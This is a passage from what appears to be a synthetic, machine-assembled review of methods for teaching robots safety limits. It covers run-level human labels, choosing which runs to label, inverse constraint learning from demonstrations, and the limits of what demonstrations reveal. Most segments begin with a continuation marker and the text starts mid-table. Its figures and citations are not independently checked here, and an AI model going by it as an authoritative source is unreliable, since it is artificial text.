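| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

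The paper concludes that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. This holds for three tasks with up to 10% of labels flipped, but Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, exceeded the safety limit at every level of noise. Even where TraCeS stayed safe, its reward sometimes dropped. In AntRun, it fell from 494 with correct labels to 364 with 10% flipped. Random flips are also a mild test, because a run with dozens of checkpoints has many correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. People's errors may be systematic, in which case more labels would not cancel them out.

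Only one experiment in the two papers used labels from a person. An annotator watched a simulated robot called HalfCheetah and labelled each run by whether the robot fell over within 150 steps. The researchers switched off the ordinary reward, so the robot learned only from these labels. They trained each method three times, with 100 labelled runs each time. The annotator then judged ten new runs from each trained robot without knowing which method had produced them.

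With TraCeS, the robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs (66.7%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for RLSF and 10 (33.3%) for the simpler method. The ranking is uncertain because TraCeS led RLSF by only five runs and its results varied widely between the three repetitions. The study does show that a person's verdicts on whole runs can train these methods, although the robot still fell in a third of its runs with TraCeS. But a fall is easy to see, and the annotator did not have to decide how close is too close.

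### Which runs to show a person

Giving even one label per run takes a long time when there are many runs. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 coffee runs would take more than five and a half hours to watch, while SECURE's users finished teaching in under an hour. Both methods therefore select only some of the runs for labelling.

RLSF asks for labels only on runs that are new enough. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and keeps a record of the codes in runs the evaluator has already seen. If a run contains enough new codes, RLSF asks for a label. As the robot's behaviour settles down, fewer runs are new, so RLSF asks for fewer labels without needing a fixed schedule. In one comparison, selecting runs by novelty gave better results with about 1,950 labelled runs than selecting them at random or by a standard measure of uncertainty did with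 2,000. In the main tests, the other methods that learned from feedback received labels for every run, which meant tens of thousands.

TraCeS selects the runs whose estimated costs are most uncertain for labelling. Its network gives a range of plausible costs for each step, and the method scores each run by dividing the standard deviation of its total cost by the average. A run with an estimated cost of 2.0 ± 0.2 scores 0.1, while one with a cost of 0.1 ± 0.1 scores 1.0 and is labelled first. With 1,000 labelled runs, this kept the average cost within the limit in all 12 tasks, compared with ten for random selection, and earned more reward than random selection in ten of the 12. In Walker2d, however, the reward was lower with 1,000 labelled runs (1,657) than with about 5,700 (2,211).

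Burnwal and colleagues reduce the work differently, by asking for labels only on some bad runs. Their algorithm compares groups of these runs with groups from a large unlabelled collection, and learns step costs that are higher for the bad groups. If 30% of the unlabelled runs are good, a group of ten has a 97% chance of containing at least one good run. When it does, the comparison tends to assign the cost to behaviour more common in the bad runs. This could suit a robot whose owner reports only incidents.

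In their 2022 position paper, Prabhakar and Billard suggest asking users about runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where their preferences are most likely to change. This could take few labels if the limit is a single distance. For a limit between 10 and 50 cm, a label at 30 cm halves the range, and five labels chosen this way narrow it to just over 1 cm. But a real limit depends on more than one distance, and people may contradict themselves most often on borderline cases.

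Querying near the boundary also requires a rough estimate of where it is. If the coffee arm has never approached the reader from behind, the estimated boundary there may be badly wrong, and the algorithm might never request a label for that route. Novelty selection would request one as soon as the arm tried the route, but it would also request labels for new routes that are obviously safe. Novelty selection therefore seems better suited to the first round of teaching, and boundary queries to later adjustments. TraCeS's uncertainty score may pick out some novel runs and some near the boundary, since its predictions varied most for runs whose cost was close to the limit. Prabhakar and Billard did not test their proposal, and neither RLSF nor TraCeS was compared with it.

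## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a limit from demonstrations?

A person who labels a run unsafe is directly reporting a judgment about it. With demonstrations, inverse constraint learning has to infer the limit from the more rewarding options that the demonstrator passed up. For example, if a user always guides the coffee arm around the open book instead of across the book, the method can infer that the arm should not cross it.

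Inferring a limit from a detour requires a known reward, because a detour suggests a limit only if the reward favors speed. It also requires a demonstrator who would have taken the shorter path if nothing had forbidden it. If the demonstrator went around a book out of habit, the algorithm will infer a limit that doesn't exist.

### Two routes to the same place

Scobee and Sastry put numbers on the inference. Their demonstrator model is a noisy reward-maximiser, who can choose any possible run but favours those with more reward:

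$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here ξ is a run and R(ξ) is its total reward. β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward, and Z is the sum of e^{βR} over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose there are only two routes, every step costs one point, and β is 1. If the route over the book is four steps shorter and nothing forbids it, the demonstrator takes the long route with probability

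$$\frac{e^{-4}}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2% of the time. If something forbids the short route, the probability is 1. A single long-route run is therefore 56 times as likely with the constraint as without it. If the short route saves only one step, the demonstrator takes the long one 27% of the time anyway, so a single run says little.

| Forbidden route | Chance of avoiding it anyway | Odds for the constraint after one run | After ten runs |
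|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps shorter | 0.018 | 56 to 1 | About 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| One step shorter | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 | About 500,000 to 1 |
| Four steps longer | 0.98 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The odds assume a 50% prior probability that the constraint exists. The figures for ten runs also assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when one person does all ten, because someone who went around the book out of habit the first time will probably do so again.

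In the last row, the limit rules out a longer route that few people would take anyway, so it would take about 165 runs to reach odds of 20 to 1. Demonstrations can't reveal a limit on something the demonstrator would never do even without the limit.

The odds also depend on β, which measures how single-mindedly people pursue the reward. When β is 0.25, a saving of four steps is no stronger evidence than a saving of one step when β is 1. An algorithm that overestimates β will therefore infer limits too readily.

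### Choosing among many possible limits

A real table has many possible routes and many possible limits. For N demonstrations D and a candidate set of constraints C, the likelihood is

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

if no demonstration breaks C, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum over only those runs that C permits, with β absorbed into the reward. The demonstrations are fixed, so the best C is the one that makes Z(C) smallest. It rules out the runs that the model most expected to see and that the demonstrator never produced.

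Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as being above paper. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when another constraint would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but two constraints chosen this way are guaranteed to remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair, and larger sets are guaranteed to remove more than 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

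The researchers first tested the algorithm on 100 simulated runs across a grid of 81 squares. It found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden squares, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the simulated agents would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

They also tested it on sixteen volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The researchers did not know the reward in advance, so they estimated it with ordinary IRL from people who had crossed the same floor without the obstacle. This handles habits well, since any detours that people make anyway become part of the reward. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, along with three free ones, but these were enough to make a path through the obstacle unlikely.

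The method requires every demonstration to respect the limit, so one careless demonstration that crossed the book would rule out the correct constraint. The volunteers were avoiding a physical object, which hardly anyone would walk through, but a preferred distance from a robot arm is less clear-cut.

### Building unsafe runs from cheaper alternatives

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes a more exact demonstrator, whose run scores the best of all safe runs on the task's objective or comes within a known margin of the best. Any better-scoring run with the same start and goal must then break the unknown limit, provided the robot could physically carry it out. The algorithm generates such runs itself, so nobody has to demonstrate unsafe behavior.

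The algorithm divides the space into cells and marks each one safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated run must be safe, and every run that scores better on the task than the demonstration must contain at least one unsafe cell. This brings back the credit assignment problem, since a better-scoring run may cross many cells. To narrow down the unsafe cell, the algorithm can keep most of a demonstration fixed and change a single point. If the changed run scores better, the new point must be unsafe.

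In a small example with 25 squares, there are about 34 million possible unsafe sets before any demonstrations. The table shows how many remain:

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe squares | Using cheaper alternatives as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further task that rewards short paths could separate the last three sets.

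Most of the tests used computed demonstrations, but in one, Chou and colleagues recorded human steering around a box and between some trees in a driving simulator. Human drivers don't find the lowest-cost path, so a run with a slightly lower cost might be safe. The researchers therefore treated an alternative as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human run's. Above that, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily, to 50% at 95% of the human run's cost and to zero at the full cost. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some runs would get the wrong label.

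The method needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove this requirement. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the robot's motion from the demonstrations and then creates alternatives in four steps:

1. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration.
2. It changes the commands at random and predicts where the robot would go.
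3. It keeps the changed stretches that earn more than the original, including an estimate of the reward still available afterwards.
4. It trains a neural network to treat these stretches as forbidden.

If the demonstrator is perfect and the predictions are exact, every stretch that passes the third step breaks the limit. The method also uses the mathematical conditions for an optimal run. If a small change would have increased the reward but the demonstrator did not make it, the limit probably stopped them.

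Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on recorded runs that may break the limit. They tested both in four simulated mazes with computed demonstrations, and scored each by the overlap between the true and learned forbidden regions, divided by the total area the two regions covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. However, the researchers set the threshold so that every method marked the riskiest 15% of the map as forbidden, so the score mainly reflects whether a method puts the limit in the right place and shows little about whether it forbids too much.

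On five simulated robots, policies that used CF-KKT's limits spent 35% to 97% fewer time steps in violation than those that used ICSDICE's. For one walking robot, violations fell from 87.5 steps per 1,000 with ICSDICE's limits to 2.8 with CF-KKT's. But the demonstrations came from trained policies and contained 50,000 steps per task. A person would need almost three hours to demonstrate that many steps at the coffee arm's five commands per second.

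### From a grid to a neural network

Checking constraints one by one is impractical for a robot with many joints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s, a), which estimates how likely it is that an action is permitted. Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current limit. Then it compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations and changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

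$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\xi)\big]$$

where ζ(ξ) is the product of the network's outputs over a run. The first term raises ζ where the demonstrator goes, and the second lowers it where the policy goes. At first, the coffee arm's policy cuts across the book. The demonstrator never does, so ζ falls there and the next policy avoids the book. Once the policy goes to the same places as the demonstrator, the two terms cancel. A further term pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.

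The demonstrations came from simulated robots that already knew the limit. In one task, a four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point but was not allowed to go too far backwards. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a variant of imitation learning that also knew the reward, and both reached the expert's performance. The researchers then gave the learned limits to two other robots, one with a different shape and one with two disabled legs. With the imitation method's limit, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots with no limit at all, which shows that a limit can look correct on the original robot and still forbid far too much for another. Only the new method's limit let them perform as well as an expert.

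Human demonstrations have been a harder test. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 keyboard-controlled runs of each of four simulated tasks. They then trained several methods on these runs, with the task reward known. These included the method of Anwar and colleagues, usually called ICRL, and VICRL, which estimates a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one.

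The SafeQIL method uses a network to estimate whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones, without inferring an explicit limit. If the state does not resemble them, the algorithm keeps its estimated value from rising far above that of a similar demonstrated state, so an unfamiliar shortcut cannot be rated much higher than what the person did.

The table gives each method's average safety cost, where lower is better, with the reward in brackets. For ICRL, it shows the results from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

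| Task | No constraint | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49.2 (27.5) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 (58.8) | 34.1 (8.2) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299.3 (19.5) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a block | 245.4 (1.5) | 178.8 (1.2) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

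The human runs had no violations and earned a positive reward in every task, which no method matched. VICRL came close in the circle task, where the limit is a simple boundary. In the goal task, VICRL and the other setting of ICRL (cost 62.6) had higher costs than the robot without a constraint. SafeQIL reduced the cost in all four tasks, but its reward was negative in two of them.

These results are much weaker than those from simulated experts, though the tasks also differ, so the human demonstrations may not be the only reason. Even 40 runs, more than most users would want to give, did not produce a safe and useful robot in any task with obstacles.

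### Why one task forbids too much

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the alternating procedure as a game between two players. Write J(π, r) for the total reward that policy π can expect and J(π, c) for its total cost under a candidate constraint c. The demonstrator's policy is π_E. The policy player solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c)$$

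and the constraint player looks for the constraint on which the policy does worst compared with the demonstrator:

$$\max_c\; J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)$$

The second choice takes the policies from all earlier rounds into account. With enough rounds, the game produces a constraint under which the robot earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe, even if the demonstrator did not earn the highest possible reward.

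The guarantee covers only the demonstrated task and doesn't ensure that the constraint is correct. Suppose a demonstrator serving coffee never moves over the reader's hand, past a lamp or over a stack of plates. Reinforcement learning usually adds random exploration, so the policy occasionally visits all three places. The constraint player gains by forbidding each of them, because the demonstrator never goes there. The robot can still serve coffee perfectly, but it can't clear the table because it is forbidden to move over the plates.

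Demonstrations of other tasks correct this. If the demonstrator also clears away the plates and switches on the lamp, a constraint on either place would count against the demonstrator as well as the policy, so only the hand remains forbidden. But the new tasks have to be ones where breaking the limit would help. A task at the far end of the table adds no evidence about the hand, because nobody would move over it anyway.

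Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint on ten tasks with different starting points and goals. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, did not help. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

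One task can be enough if the designer already knows what kind of limit to look for. When the candidate constraints were simple functions of the robot's speed, the algorithm recovered the true speed limit from a single task. A coffee robot might also need few tasks if its designer knows that the limit is a minimum distance but not how large that distance is.

For tasks that nobody has demonstrated, the researchers prove a weaker guarantee. If the demonstrated tasks are a large enough random sample of those the robot will face, the robot will be nearly as safe as the demonstrator on average. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many demonstrated tasks. Even if the robot is safe on average, it can still be unsafe in a particular task.

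### Doing without the reward

The task reward may be hard to write down. A driver's choices, for example, depend on the route, how rushed they are and how smoothly they like to drive. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore relies only on the demonstrations being safe.

Their method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrated way of behaving by its average total for a list of features. For the coffee arm, these could be the seconds spent within 30 cm of the person and the seconds with the cup tilted by more than 10 degrees. Suppose three demonstrators average (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). If each limit is a ceiling on some weighted sum of the two features, and all three demonstrators stay below it, any mixture of them does too. The safe set is therefore the triangle between the three points:

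$$S = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\;\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

where f(π) lists the feature averages of policy π, and π_i is the i-th demonstrated policy. A new policy that averages (1, 1) is inside the triangle and allowed. One that averages (3, 2) is outside and forbidden, though the users might have accepted it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

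The guarantee depends on which features are listed. If users care about speed and the list leaves it out, a policy inside the triangle may still be too fast. The limits also apply to averages over runs, so a policy can meet them even if some runs go badly.

Lindner and colleagues also argue against using ordinary IRL to learn a penalty, because for some soft limits no penalty reliably produces the right behaviour. Suppose a limit lets the arm cross the book in at most half of its runs, and crossing saves one point. The best permitted policy crosses exactly half the time. If the penalty is below one point, the robot always crosses, and if it is above one point, the robot never does. At exactly one point, both routes are equally good, so always crossing counts as optimal even though it breaks the limit. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of tasks, no single penalty explains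 the demonstrations of both. Kim and colleagues reply that this second result does not affect their method, because the method scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

In simulated grids, CoCoRL always produced safe policies, while none of three IRL methods did, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. In a driving simulation, the IRL methods' policies mostly avoided crashes but didn't keep to speed limits or safe distances. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe even when the demonstrations showed only left and right turns and the task was to drive straight on.

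All the demonstrations were synthetic, and CoCoRL needed about 200 of them to drive well. When the safe set was small, the search occasionally found no policy inside it, and the car waited in front of the intersection by default. Kim and colleagues criticise the approach for this kind of caution, since a robot that can only mix earlier behaviour may do very badly at a new task. An algorithm that knows the reward can distinguish places the demonstrator had reason to avoid from places they had no reason to visit, but CoCoRL forbids both unless a demonstration shows otherwise.

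### When some of the runs are failures

The algorithms so far had to infer what was unsafe from safe demonstrations, but a few labelled failures can show this directly. *SafeDICE*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues, assumes a small set of runs known to break the limit and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad runs. Nobody has to pick out the good runs or write down a reward.

One simple approach would be to imitate the unlabelled runs while staying as different as possible from the failures. But the usual measure of difference has no upper limit, so training can become unstable as the algorithm keeps increasing it. SafeDICE instead subtracts the failures from the mixture. If a share α of the collection is bad, then

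$$d_{\text{good}} = \frac{d_{\text{unlabelled}} - \alpha\, d_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha}$$

where each d gives the share of time that the runs spend in each state and action. To estimate α, the algorithm looks for the behaviour that is rarest in the collection relative to the failures. It assumes that good runs never contain this behaviour. Suppose the coffee runs divide their time as follows:

| Position of the arm | Failures | Unlabelled runs | Good runs, as calculated |
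|---|---|---|---|
| Over the reader's hand | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| On the detour | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| At the starting point | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The smallest ratio is 20/50, so α is 0.4. Subtracting 40% of the failures from the mixture leaves no time over the hand. The starting point keeps its full share of the time, although the arm spends just as much time there in the failures. An algorithm that penalised everything in the failures would have discouraged the robot from starting at all. If good runs spend a little time over the hand, the estimate of α is too high and SafeDICE errs on the side of caution by removing that behaviour too.

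The calculation also gives each step a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its share in the good runs to its share in the unlabelled ones. The reward is about 0.4 for the detour, 0 for the starting point and minus infinity for the hand. In practice, the algorithm replaces minus infinity with a finite number. The policy then imitates the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to steps that lead to high rewards.

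Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks, using runs from policies trained either to respect the limit or to ignore it. SafeDICE was safer than four other methods on every measure except the average amount of violation in the worst tenth of runs, in one task where some violations were unavoidable. When they cut the number of labelled failures for a walking robot from 50 to 5, SafeDICE's advantage over the other methods grew. A person could label five runs in a few minutes, although the method also needs a large collection of unlabelled runs.

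Labelled failures can reveal limits that safe demonstrations cannot. If a user has no reason to tilt the cup, careful runs give no evidence about whether tilting is safe, but one labelled spill gives some. Labels also make it unnecessary to assume that the demonstrator would have taken a shortcut if there were no limit. However, SafeDICE learns a policy for the recorded task, not a separate limit, so a user who wanted the robot to wipe the table would need to record that task too.

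## What can inverse reinforcement learning not recover about a limit?

Demonstrations of more tasks can correct some of the mistakes that inverse constraint learning makes. But even with unlimited, error-free demonstrations from someone who behaves exactly as it assumes, the algorithm could not infer how much the demonstrator wanted whatever the limit ruled out. It also could not distinguish a collision from the moment when a collision became unavoidable. If it stored the limit as a penalty, it could not determine how large a penalty the next task needs.

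### One behaviour, many rewards

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, where a limit allows the second action at most 75% of the time. In the coffee task, the first action could be going around the book and the second going over it, if the reader accepts the second route in up to 75% of runs.

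Going around earns 0 and going over earns 2. The demonstrator is a noisy reward-maximiser, as in Scobee and Sastry's model with β set to 1. Without the limit, they would go over the book with probability

$$\frac{e^2}{1+e^2} \approx 0.88$$

The limit reduces this to 75%. If going over earned 5 instead of 2, the demonstrator would go over 99% of the time without the limit, but still 75% of the time with it. Any reward above ln 3, or about 1.1, gives the same 75% under the limit, and a reward of exactly ln 3 gives 75% with no limit.

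| Reward for going over | Limit | Share of runs over the book | Share if nothing limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | None | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 99% |

An algorithm given neither the reward nor the limit cannot separate these explanations, however many runs it has. If it were given the reward of 2, it would predict 88% and could infer the limit from the observed 75%. If it were given the limit, it could infer that the reward is at least 1.1.

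Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version. When there is no limit and the demonstrator is noisy in this way, IRL can recover the reward except for changes called potential shaping. These add reward for entering a state and subtract a matching amount for leaving it, so they never affect which behaviour is best. If there is a limit and the demonstrator goes right up to it, there is a further unknown, because the reward for whatever the limit restricts can rise by any amount without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator stays well inside the limit, this unknown disappears, but the demonstrations then give no evidence of the limit, because the demonstrator would behave the same without it.

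Hard limits are easier to detect, at least in theory. Given unlimited runs, a noisy demonstrator will eventually take every permitted route, so a route that never appears must be forbidden. The reward that route would have earned is still unknown.

This matters when a robot has to work under new conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested it on a grid of 36 squares, with rewards on two squares and limits on how much time the robot could spend in two zones. They gave the algorithm the demonstrator's exact behaviour rather than a sample of runs. They compared a version of IRL that was given the limits with one that ignored them. Each version learned the reward twice, once with possible rewards restricted to the 20 squares on the edge and once without that restriction. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour scored below the best possible, where the score combines the true reward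 with a bonus for varied behaviour.

| IRL version | Squares that could carry a reward | Shortfall with the original limits | Shortfall after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the limits | 20 on the edge | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Knew the limits | All 36 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignored the limits | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored the limits | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, IRL that ignored the limits had enough freedom in the reward to imitate the demonstrator almost perfectly, because it could explain the avoided zones by giving them a low reward. That reward failed once the limits were removed. The paper proves that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under new dynamics and any new limits only if IRL has recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant. A designer can sometimes make this possible by restricting where rewards may lie, as in the first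 row, but IRL can't do it for arbitrary rewards.

Researchers who want to learn the limit usually avoid the problem by supplying the reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes a known reward and learns only one constraint, because many combinations of rewards and constraints could generate the same demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by never inferring the reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both. They split the learned reward into a part for the task and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint, and choose the split using a measure of how much policies differ. This rule always gives an answer, but whether the answer is correct depends on an assumption that can't be tested using the demonstrations.

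### The wall and the braking distance

If the algorithm knows the reward, it can work out which rewarding states the demonstrator avoided, but a careful demonstrator also avoids some harmless states.

If reaction time is ignored, a car approaching a wall at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. A safe driver travelling at 10 m/s is therefore never closer to the wall than 10 m in a car that brakes at 5 m/s², or 20 m in one that brakes at 2.5 m/s².

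| Speed | Closest safe distance, braking at 5 m/s² | Closest safe distance, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

Both cars have the same failure set, which contains only the states in which the car has hit the wall. Their inevitable-failure sets differ, and each driver's behaviour reflects the set for their own car.

Qadri and colleagues prove that demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the inevitable-failure set. Their lemma compares two demonstrators who earn as much reward as they can, one avoiding only the failure set and the other avoiding the whole inevitable-failure set. Anyone who enters the inevitable-failure set will go on to fail, so the first demonstrator has to stay out of it too. The second also stays out of the failure set, because it lies inside the larger one. The same policies are therefore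 best for both. By the same reasoning, any set that contains the failure set and lies within the inevitable-failure set would also explain the demonstrations.

Their theorem shows which of these sets an idealised algorithm returns. The algorithm first trains a policy with no limit. A term in the reward favours varied behaviour, so this policy visits every state at least occasionally. The algorithm then scores each state s by comparing how often the policy and the demonstrator visit it:

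$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

The score is infinite for any state the demonstrator never visits, so the algorithm forbids that state. A safe demonstrator never enters the inevitable-failure set. If they visit every other state at least occasionally, the algorithm forbids exactly that set. With a wall, for example, it forbids both hitting the wall and being too close to brake in time.

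The theorem therefore depends on full coverage, meaning that the demonstrator must visit every state from which failure is still avoidable. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because only their combined runs need to cover the safe states. Without full coverage, the algorithm also forbids safe states that nobody visited. Even unlimited data may leave some safe states unvisited. For example, if the only way into a courtyard is through a wall, no careful driver will enter it, even though the courtyard itself is safe.

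Qadri and colleagues tested the result with a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed it off course. The state was the car's position and heading. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations, with various starting points and goals, from policies trained with knowledge of the obstacle. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm and compared the learned limits with inevitable-failure sets they had calculated on a grid of eight million points.

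The learned limits resembled the calculated sets. The limit was close to the obstacle for the agile car and noticeably larger for the less agile one. Researchers in this field often use agile simulated robots, which can turn or stop almost at once, so the limit and the obstacle nearly coincide. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier work missed the difference between them. They attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations did not cover. The experiment supports the theorem for one simple car with computed demonstrators, but it doesn't test whether people's demonstrations cover enough states.

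If the robot will not change, learning the larger, inevitable-failure set is an advantage, because a safety filter has to keep the robot out of that set anyway, and calculating it normally requires knowing the failure set first. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines the two fields by using inferred constraints to train barrier functions.

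### Moving the limit to another machine

A limit learned from one machine can be too strict for another. Suppose an algorithm learns a limit from the car with weak brakes and a designer installs it in the car with strong brakes. At 10 m/s, the second car has to stay 20 m from the wall, although 10 m would be enough. The limit is over-conservative because it forbids states from which the second car could still stop.

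In the other direction, the limit forbids the car with weak brakes from being closer than 10 m to the wall at 10 m/s. This is harmless if the route-planning algorithm accounts for the weak brakes. To avoid being at 10 m with that speed, the car has to start braking at 20 m, as it should anyway. But a filter that intervenes only when the car reaches the learned boundary will act too late. A car that starts braking at 2.5 m/s² from 10 m/s, 10 m from the wall, hits it at about 7 m/s.

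Qadri and colleagues agree that a limit learned from a very agile machine, which can always escape, transfers without excess caution. However, they conclude that a limit from a moderately agile machine is over-conservative on a less agile one. This doesn't follow from their assumption that the less agile machine has the larger inevitable-failure set, which places the transferred limit between the failure set and the new machine's inevitable-failure set. By the argument in their lemma, avoiding any set between those two produces the same behaviour as avoiding the failure set alone. In the two-car example, the transferred limit makes the second car brake at 20 m and no earlier. Transfer is over-conservative only when the learned limit includes states from which the new machine could still escape.

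When a user guides a coffee robot's arm by hand, the recordings partly reflect how quickly the user can stop the arm, which may be faster or slower than the motors can stop it.

Qadri and colleagues propose, but do not test, a way to recover the failure set. Researchers would collect demonstrations from several machines, learn a limit for each and forbid only the states that every limit forbids. With the two cars, this would give 10 m at 10 m/s, which is the limit of the car with better brakes. The other machines add nothing if one is better in every respect, but they could help if the machines have different strengths. For example, if one car brakes well and another turns well, fewer states may trap both cars than trap either one alone.

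They also suggest learning the limit from features that do not depend on how the machine moves. Suppose the limit for the two cars could depend on distance but not speed. A driver who sometimes parks right next to the wall shows that every distance above zero is acceptable, so only the wall is forbidden. Each car's planner can then calculate its own braking distance. But the designer has to know in advance that distance is the right feature, and the driver needs a reason to park next to the wall.

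### When a new task outbids the penalty

A learned limit may also have to hold when the task changes, but the new task's rewards can outweigh a learned penalty. In the example of the jug on the coffee table, a 10-point penalty for moving over the reader's hand no longer prevents that move if a new task gives 12 points more reward for that route.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case on a grid two squares wide and five high. The robot starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points at the top left. The middle square of the left column is forbidden, so the demonstrator goes around it through the right column. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.7, which makes the detour less valuable. From the square just below the forbidden one, going straight on is worth 4.9 points and turning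 right is worth 2.4.

A penalty of 3 lowers the value of going straight on to 1.9, so the robot turns right like the demonstrator. In the new task, reaching the goal earns 20 points and some moves in other squares have random results. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 points after the penalty and turning right about 4.0, so the robot enters the forbidden square. Even without the random moves, turning right would be worth only 4.8, so the higher reward alone is enough to cause this.

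Any penalty above 2.5 is consistent with the demonstrations, but the new task requires one above 5.7. Nothing in the first task could have shown this. Multiplying every learned penalty by 1,000 to be safe would also multiply any errors, and a learned function is rarely exact. If it mistakenly gives a harmless state a penalty of 0.01, that penalty becomes 10 points, and the robot may avoid places it needs to go.

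Soft limits have the same problem. In the example with the book, a noisy robot that earns 2 points for going over the book, with a penalty of 0.9, does so in 75% of runs. If the reward rises to 3 and the penalty stays the same, the robot goes over in 89% of runs, whereas a constraint limiting it to 75% would still have held.

### Is constraint learning necessary?

These examples seem to favour constraints over penalties, but constraints are harder to learn. The usual method runs three nested searches, for the constraint c, the policy, and a multiplier λ that sets how heavily to penalise the policy for breaking the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search for λ is unnecessary.

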